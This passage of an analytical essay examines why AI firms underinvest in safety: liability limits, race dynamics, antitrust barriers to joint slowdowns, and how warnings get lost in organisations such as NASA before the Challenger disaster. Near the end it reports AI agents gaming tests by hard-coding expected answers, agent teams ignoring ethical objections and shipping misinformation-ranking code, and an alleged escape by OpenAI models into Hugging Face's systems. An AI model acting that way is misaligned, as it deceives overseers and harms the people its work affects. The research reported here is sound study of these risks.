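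Some firms do take expensive precautions. For example, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, by late November 2026 Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. The request suggests that the company does not think voluntary care is enough.

### Reputation and investors

The prospect of losing customers after killing thousands of people does not increase the most a firm can lose. A good reputation is valuable because of the sales it will bring, and those are already part of what the firm is worth. If an accident destroys the company, it loses the whole $100 billion, reputation included. Reputation works better against small accidents, which a firm survives and customers remember.

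The stock market also does too little to discipline a reckless company. A share price reflects profits and losses expected far into the future, but only those that shareholders will bear, and it can't fall below zero. A 1% chance of ruin lowers the value of a $100 billion firm by about $1 billion, however many people the accident would kill. Within that limit, prices do respond to liability. Akey and Appel found that shares in the parent companies with most to gain from *Bestfoods* rose by about 1% relative to the rest around the Supreme Court hearing, because investors expected them to escape cleanup costs.

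Distant losses count for even less. To an investor who wants a return of 7% a year, a $100 billion loss thirty years from now is equivalent to a loss of about $13 billion today. Extinction is especially hard for markets to price, because a trader who correctly predicts it would not survive to collect the profit.

Investors who own the whole market are a more serious counterweight. Pension funds and index funds hold shares in almost every large company, so if one company caused a catastrophe, they would lose on all of them. Suppose $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in harm fell on other listed companies. Halving the risk would then be worth $20 billion to shareholders as a whole, four times the cost of the testing, so they ought to insist on it.

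In practice they would struggle to. A fund that owned 5% of every company would gain $1 billion for its investors, but a manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only about $500,000 a year from that. This would not pay for much research into what an AI company ought to test. Outside shareholders may also lack the votes. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a company its founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The funds might not want AI companies to slow down, since they also own the businesses that hope to profit from AI. The *Bestfoods* evidence is also discouraging, because pollution increased most at plants with publicly traded parents, though index funds were much smaller then.

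### Private gains and shared losses

Even a firm rich enough to pay for a harm may neglect to prevent it, because the people who make the decision gain early and the losses come late. Hooker Chemical buried waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls in the 1940s and early 1950s. The danger became a national scandal only in 1978, when President Carter ordered people out of their homes. By then, any manager who saved money by dumping there had enjoyed the benefit for decades. The cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million. Akey and Appel also cite Shapira and Zingales's argument that firms know about their legal liability for pollution but are not necessarily deterred by it.

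Executive pay can make this worse. Suppose a chief executive holds options to buy the company's shares later at today's price of $100. A gamble with an even chance of taking the share price to $180 or to zero is bad for shareholders, whose shares would be worth $90 on average. But the executive would make $80 a share if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, an average gain of $40. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from firms whose executives stood to gain most from swings in the share price, with no clear effect at the other firms. They advise caution about this comparison because, within each set of firms, the plants affected by the ruling also differed in other ways from the unaffected ones.

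Much safety work is also a public good, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for others, who are hard to exclude. Friedman argues that tools for keeping AI systems under control are public goods because rivals can easily copy them once they are released. For example, a tool that cost $2 billion to develop and saved each of five firms $500 million in expected losses would be worth $2.5 billion to the five together, before counting any benefit to the public, but only $500 million to the firm that developed it. The problem is smaller for safety work that also improves the product, since customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions. It is greatest for protection against rare disasters that customers never see.

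### Firms that think the risk is small

A firm can also spend too little because of an honest mistake about the danger, whereas all the causes so far can operate even in a firm that knows exactly how dangerous its work is. Suppose the firm in the example had $10 trillion and would have to pay for all the harm, so that its incentives were perfect. If it believed the chance of disaster was 0.01% when it was really 1%, it would expect the testing to save only $0.5 billion, and it would again decline to do it.

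Expert estimates vary enough that a firm could make a mistake of this size. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of the respondents put it at 25% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts it above 50%. A firm could choose almost any number and find a qualified person who agrees with it. Firms can also err the other way and give up valuable products because of a danger that does not exist.

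Firms may err towards optimism, because people who think a technology is likely to kill everyone are less willing to build it. Amodei's estimate, which is well above the survey's median, is evidence that this is not always so.

Raising damages does little to sway a firm that is optimistic about the risk, because it does not expect to pay them. Better evidence might change its mind, or a rule could give the decision to someone else. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm is honestly optimistic or merely judgment-proof, and it may be both, since a firm that will profit from a release has a motive to believe the lower estimate of the risk.

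## Why competition makes it costly for one firm to be careful alone

The firm in the last section's example had no competitors. Suppose it now has one, and the extra testing takes three months as well as costing $5 billion. The rival could release a similar model first and win customers who never come back. The careful firm would lose its market, and the public would face much the same danger from the rival's model. A firm that would otherwise pay for the testing might therefore skip it.

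### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this problem into a small mathematical model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

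c − s

and the team with the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

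In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains εes/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous if it does, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en)

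If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

Extra teams raise the danger because each team still gains as much from carelessness but is less likely to face the consequences. In a field of five, a team wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom faces the risk it has added to its own AI. Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates losing gains more by overtaking a rival. The danger is lower when µ is high, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners. When µ is close to zero, carelessness decides the race and no team takes precautions.

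The formulas for the three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when µ = 2, which means that the range of skill is twice the most that a team can gain by dropping all its precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
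| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the second team can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and this is not worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. A leader with a wide gap can therefore be careful without being overtaken, while one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

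In this model, the race is at least as safe when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, as when they know more. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, µ = 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

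These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, only the first AI matters, but a real company that releases the second-best AI may still do good business. Safety in the model always slows a team down, but in practice some safety work improves the product. The teams know exactly how much risk they are running, so the model leaves out honest over-optimism, which would make things worse. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', but real companies hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's methods. This probably keeps them closer together than in the model, and a close race is dangerous when capabilities are public. The modelled teams also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, mergers and shared technology as ways out of the race.

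There is no accepted way to measure enmity or µ for real companies, so the percentages show only the direction of each factor's effect. Frontier developers are probably closest to the last column, since they sell models that anyone can test. But the result about knowledge concerns only capabilities, so it gives companies no reason to hide their level of caution from one another.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

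In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, which they define as a situation in which all would be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Felstead quotes this definition in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

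Two well-known games have this outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to chase hares will do the same. In this game, a firm does better by being careful if the others are careful too.

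With two firms, the payoffs to one of them might look like this:

| This firm | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 4 |
| Careless | Careful | 4 | 3 |
| Careless | Careless | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in what a firm would do if it were sure that its rival was being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would take advantage of the rival by being careless, so its promise to be careful can't be trusted unless someone can punish it for breaking that promise. In the stag hunt, it would be careful too. With these numbers, it should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful, so inspections that show each firm the other is being careful might be enough without penalties.

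Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma because any company or country that slows down alone takes a commercial risk. But being careful alone is also the worst outcome in a stag hunt. The failure of earlier appeals doesn't show which game the companies are in either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, as in a stag hunt. But companies would also have carried on if they were in a prisoner's dilemma or saw no point in pausing. Dario Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for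 researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Better evidence would come from how a company acts when it has little to fear from its rivals. If a company with a long lead uses some of it to work on safety, or keeps to a slower pace after inspectors confirm that its competitors have slowed, it is behaving like a player in a stag hunt. If it asks for inspections of everyone else but resists being inspected itself, or secretly speeds up once the others slow down, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Internal plans for what to do if a rival paused would be especially informative. Public support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence, because firms in both games would prefer a joint slowdown to an unrestrained race.

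Even among companies that sincerely want safety, Felstead points out, each may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Proof that a rival had slowed down would not change the mind of a company that distrusted the rival's judgement.

### What companies and their staff said in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. According to Felstead, the company wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause its work if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front.

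More than a thousand employees of competing companies then signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28. A copy of the signatory list made that day listed 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By August 2 the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

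The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" development as AI systems do more of the work. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reports.

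The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure, since many of them had a commercial reason not to say so, but it did not commit any company to anything.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. His second was that in July, OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

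Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with nearly the same access as employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could not take the second or third step alone, and Amodei named no slower pace in the essay that the company would keep to if those steps failed. He also made clear that pacing does not mean halting model training.

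In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise applies whatever rivals do, but Anthropic itself judges the danger, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to put off concluding that AI cannot be built safely.

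In 2026 Anthropic bound itself to let outside evaluators monitor it, whether or not other companies did the same, but it made slowing down conditional on what its competitors did. This is roughly what the race model predicts, because admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead far less than a delay does. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model is some evidence against the model, since its rivals had not agreed to wait.

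### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several frameworks have allowed the developer to relax its rules if competitors do not follow similar ones.

Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks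 had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. According to a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026), it would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research and development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The older clause applied when a rival was reckless, whereas the new one would apply even if a rival close behind were perfectly careful. Similarly, the leader in the race model is only as careful as its lead allows when everyone's capabilities are public.

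A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint does little to reduce the danger and may lose the market to the least careful company. But such a clause can also lead several companies to relax their safeguards in turn. One company lowers its safeguards in response to a second, and a third then cites them both. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Cravath describes Anthropic's commitments as non-binding, so Anthropic could always have dropped them, and it remains free to delay when it has no lead.

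### Why an agreement is legally risky

The obvious remedy is for the companies to agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn some kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause closely resembles one.

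Felstead shows how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to stop together, a court might hold the contract illegal per se. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk is somewhere in between.

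Companies will trust a pause only if it has clear terms, a duty to notify the others, inspections and consequences for cheating, but all of these help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be much of a defence even under the rule of reason. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is so large and falls mostly on outsiders, but no company can count on that.

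Four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing products, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. They call this a quality-adjusted overcharge, in contrast to the price increase that antitrust plaintiffs usually allege. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement, though they concede that it has not yet affected the models on sale.

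The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public. According to the complaint, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support that day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. No such waiver exists, so the plaintiffs use his statement as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

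Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down for safety on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This is a coherent reading of the law, but it means that, without action by Congress, a company can slow down only on its own, which puts it at a competitive disadvantage. If every company is waiting for the others, permission to slow down alone will not change much.

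The public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement. According to the complaint itself, Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which concerns evaluators rather than pace, and saying that progress should be slower is not the same as promising a rival that you will slow down. Private contacts between the companies may be stronger evidence. The plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

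No court has yet ruled on any of this. According to Levine, as of October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies, which had until October 14 or 15 to respond. The court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23 and had not certified a class.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the US antitrust agencies issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help with research, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue over a pause. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term. A general antitrust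 exemption has powerful opponents. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude.

### A race to the top?

Amodei believes that competition can also push companies towards safety, and he says this is a large part of the reason for founding Anthropic. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company develops a safety method and publishes it so that others can adopt it. Its good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices to keep up. When new recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, he tells them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

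If he is right, the race model's first step is wrong, because precautions would sometimes raise a team's score instead of lowering it. There is some evidence for this. Altman accepted the proposal for embedded evaluators on the day Amodei made it, before any law required them. But the account of recruitment comes from an executive with a strong interest in believing it, and he does not say how many practices spread this way or how much firms gave up to adopt them. The mechanism should work best for precautions that recruits and customers can see and that take little time, and worst for delaying a profitable model, because rivals gain from the delay even if they admire it.

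Amodei also acknowledges that a company can do more to push its competitors towards safety when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic must therefore keep building more capable models to have the influence that is supposed to make such models safer. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish this strategy from ordinary competition, except by looking at what the company gives up. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices would be evidence that the strategy differs from ordinary competition, but in February the company loosened its policy on delays, which points the other way.

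Others object to companies setting the pace at all, even if they mean well. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between the most powerful technology companies control its safety. Companies that agree on a pace will choose one that suits them, and may set it too fast for public safety or use it to protect their lead against newcomers. Amodei accepts at least part of this objection, since he asks for legislation on pace and writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

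## How warnings are lost inside organisations of people and of AI agents

Rivalry and limited liability can lead a company's leaders to accept a danger they understand. Organisations also run into dangers that their leaders barely know about, even though people lower down have seen them clearly and warned of them.

In a large organisation, the person who notices a fault rarely has the power to stop the work. The warning has to pass through several managers, each of whom decides whether it is worth the next one's time. If four managers in a row each pass on a serious warning 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. They can't forward everything, because most warnings turn out not to matter and nobody at the top could read them all. People also feel less responsible for a problem when they share responsibility for it. An engineer who has reported a fault may think of it as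 the manager's problem, while the manager assumes that the safety office would object if it were serious.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The seals in a joint of one of its two booster rockets had failed. These seals were rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold and are then slow to fill the gap when the rocket ignites. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the effect of cold on the seals the night before the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened to their warning.

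Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned on the afternoon of January 27 that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. At 5:45 pm Eastern time, they raised their concerns by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, thought that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting the officials above Marshall. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was also on the call, took it to be only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to alert those officials.

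On a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. Soot had leaked past a ring on that flight, but also on one launched at 75°F. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later accepted that he might have used some of the words of a much-repeated remark, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

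Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

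Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening it had to prove instead that they would fail, and it couldn't. This reversal probably mattered more than any technical argument, because the data were too thin to prove either case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

Mulloy considered Thiokol's objections settled at his level and, as with many other matters, did not report them to his superiors. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, told the commission that they had not known of the objections. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

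### How damage became normal

In the archives on the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found people who had followed NASA's procedures. She had first read the case as one of "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her explanation in *System Effects* begins years before the launch. After a flight with damaged O-rings, engineers would study the damage, make a fix and judge the shuttle safe to fly, and it would come back. The next flight often had less damage, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some damage looked like a freak event, while damage that kept recurring came to seem normal for the shuttle. NASA accepted a little damage, then more, until flying with damaged rings was routine, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

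A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. A machine with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would complete 24 flights safely about 38% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would do so about 8% of the time.

NASA's formal safeguards weakened as concern about the O-rings faded. In December 1982 it had classed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Worse damage in 1985 led to a constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The booster project did not class the O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered NASA's system for tracking anomalies.

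Vaughan thinks everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but the commission found that top officials knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers. Both can be right, because the officials heard that erosion had happened again but was not a concern, and they relied on the project's own engineers to tell them if it was one. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the information gets lost without anybody hiding it.

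Deadline pressure also worked indirectly. NASA needed regular flights to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no time for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. This account explains the years of erosion better than it explains the evening before the launch, when a customer's displeasure seems to have influenced Thiokol's managers more than any new data did.

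Vaughan's argument gained force in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Foam had broken off the fuel tank at launch and hit the left wing. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers refused. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and managers saw the damage as something to repair after landing. Since Challenger, NASA had replaced managers, rewritten its review rules and created a central safety office. But that office lacked direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, whose funding still came from the programmes they were checking.

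### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

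Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. More safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are built into the system, even if they are rare. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents could be so terrible.

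Challenger was not an accident of this kind, as Perrow himself said, because engineers had identified the part that would fail and the weather that would make it fail. He thought that managers had simply used their power over engineers, and that Vaughan overstated the role of culture. Vaughan holds that NASA could have prevented both shuttle accidents, because problems that build up for years give an organisation many chances to step in. An organisation that always listened to its engineers could still have an accident like Three Mile Island. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, however, because its supporters can say that any complex system that hasn't failed yet has been lucky.

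### What aircraft carriers do differently

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what became known as high-reliability organisations, which had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicted. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, a young crew with high turnover launches and lands jets on a moving deck. The researchers found that even a junior sailor could stop a landing. When the pace was high, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Several people watched each landing and talked constantly. In one case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His commanders diverted the aircraft in the air, searched the deck, and held a ceremony the next day to commend him.

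Air traffic controllers help an overloaded colleague without waiting for orders. Since 1976, US controllers and pilots have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, with some protection from penalties.

A sailor on the carrier can stop the work because of a suspicion, whereas Boisjoly had to prove his case. But sending a jet round again costs little, while delaying a new AI model could cost a developer months of sales. Carriers also have money for spare people and constant training, and they aren't racing competitors.

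Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near-accidents with US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found more support for Perrow than for the Berkeley researchers, although an optimist could count it as a success that no weapon detonated by accident in any of his cases.

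Aircraft carriers and air traffic control also became safe partly by learning from accidents. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost hundreds of aircraft a year in the early 1950s, and used what they learned from the wrecks. An organisation that could cause extinction can't learn that way, so it has to rely on drills and near misses. Near misses help only if people treat them as warnings, and NASA took its own as reassurance. The small failure must also resemble the large one. When a harmless virus escapes from a laboratory, it exposes flaws in the same doors and procedures that would have to contain a lethal one, but a weak AI system's clumsy misbehaviour may reveal little about a system that can hide what it is doing. The power to stop work and rewards for reporting mistakes should carry over best, because an organisation can adopt both before anything has gone wrong.

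### When the staff are AI agents

Companies now give whole projects to teams of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents have no careers to protect, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which could make such teams safer than teams of people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on the same 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

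In ten tasks, a consultancy made up of AI agents wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a real case in which a US federal agency had penalised illegal conduct. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to simulate a discussion among them. A panel of seven AI models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for its value to the client and, separately, for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models.

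In the other two tasks, a software team with a project manager and several programmers wrote code, which the researchers ran. One program recommended news articles and was scored on total views and the share of misinformation. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and was scored on cost and missed cases.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better at business and worse at ethics than a single agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

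| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

One consultancy client was a bank that wanted more profit from lending and had noticed that poorer and minority customers paid the most in fees. In one run, the single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans. A team of agents proposed finding customers in postal districts with household incomes below $45,000 and steering them into repeated refinancing. Some agents in the team had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan for paperwork to satisfy regulators.

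Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the consultancy gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, those from single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on the seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also gave single agents higher scores, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

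Shen and colleagues give two explanations, based on reading the agents' messages and code. The first is that splitting up a task gave each agent a narrow problem, and agents tended to drop any constraint not written into their part. The second is that when an agent objected, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation while another wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. Programmers had to approve one another's work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve it.

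The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results do not show how often teams act unethically in ordinary work. The ethics gap between teams and single agents also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no gap because its single agents scored poorly on ethics too. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained in the news task, and a few of the consultancy teams still produced very unethical proposals.

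### Cheating that spreads

A shared record of past work can affect AI agents much as a run of safe flights affected NASA. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He told the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing the wrong answer the test expected into its program.

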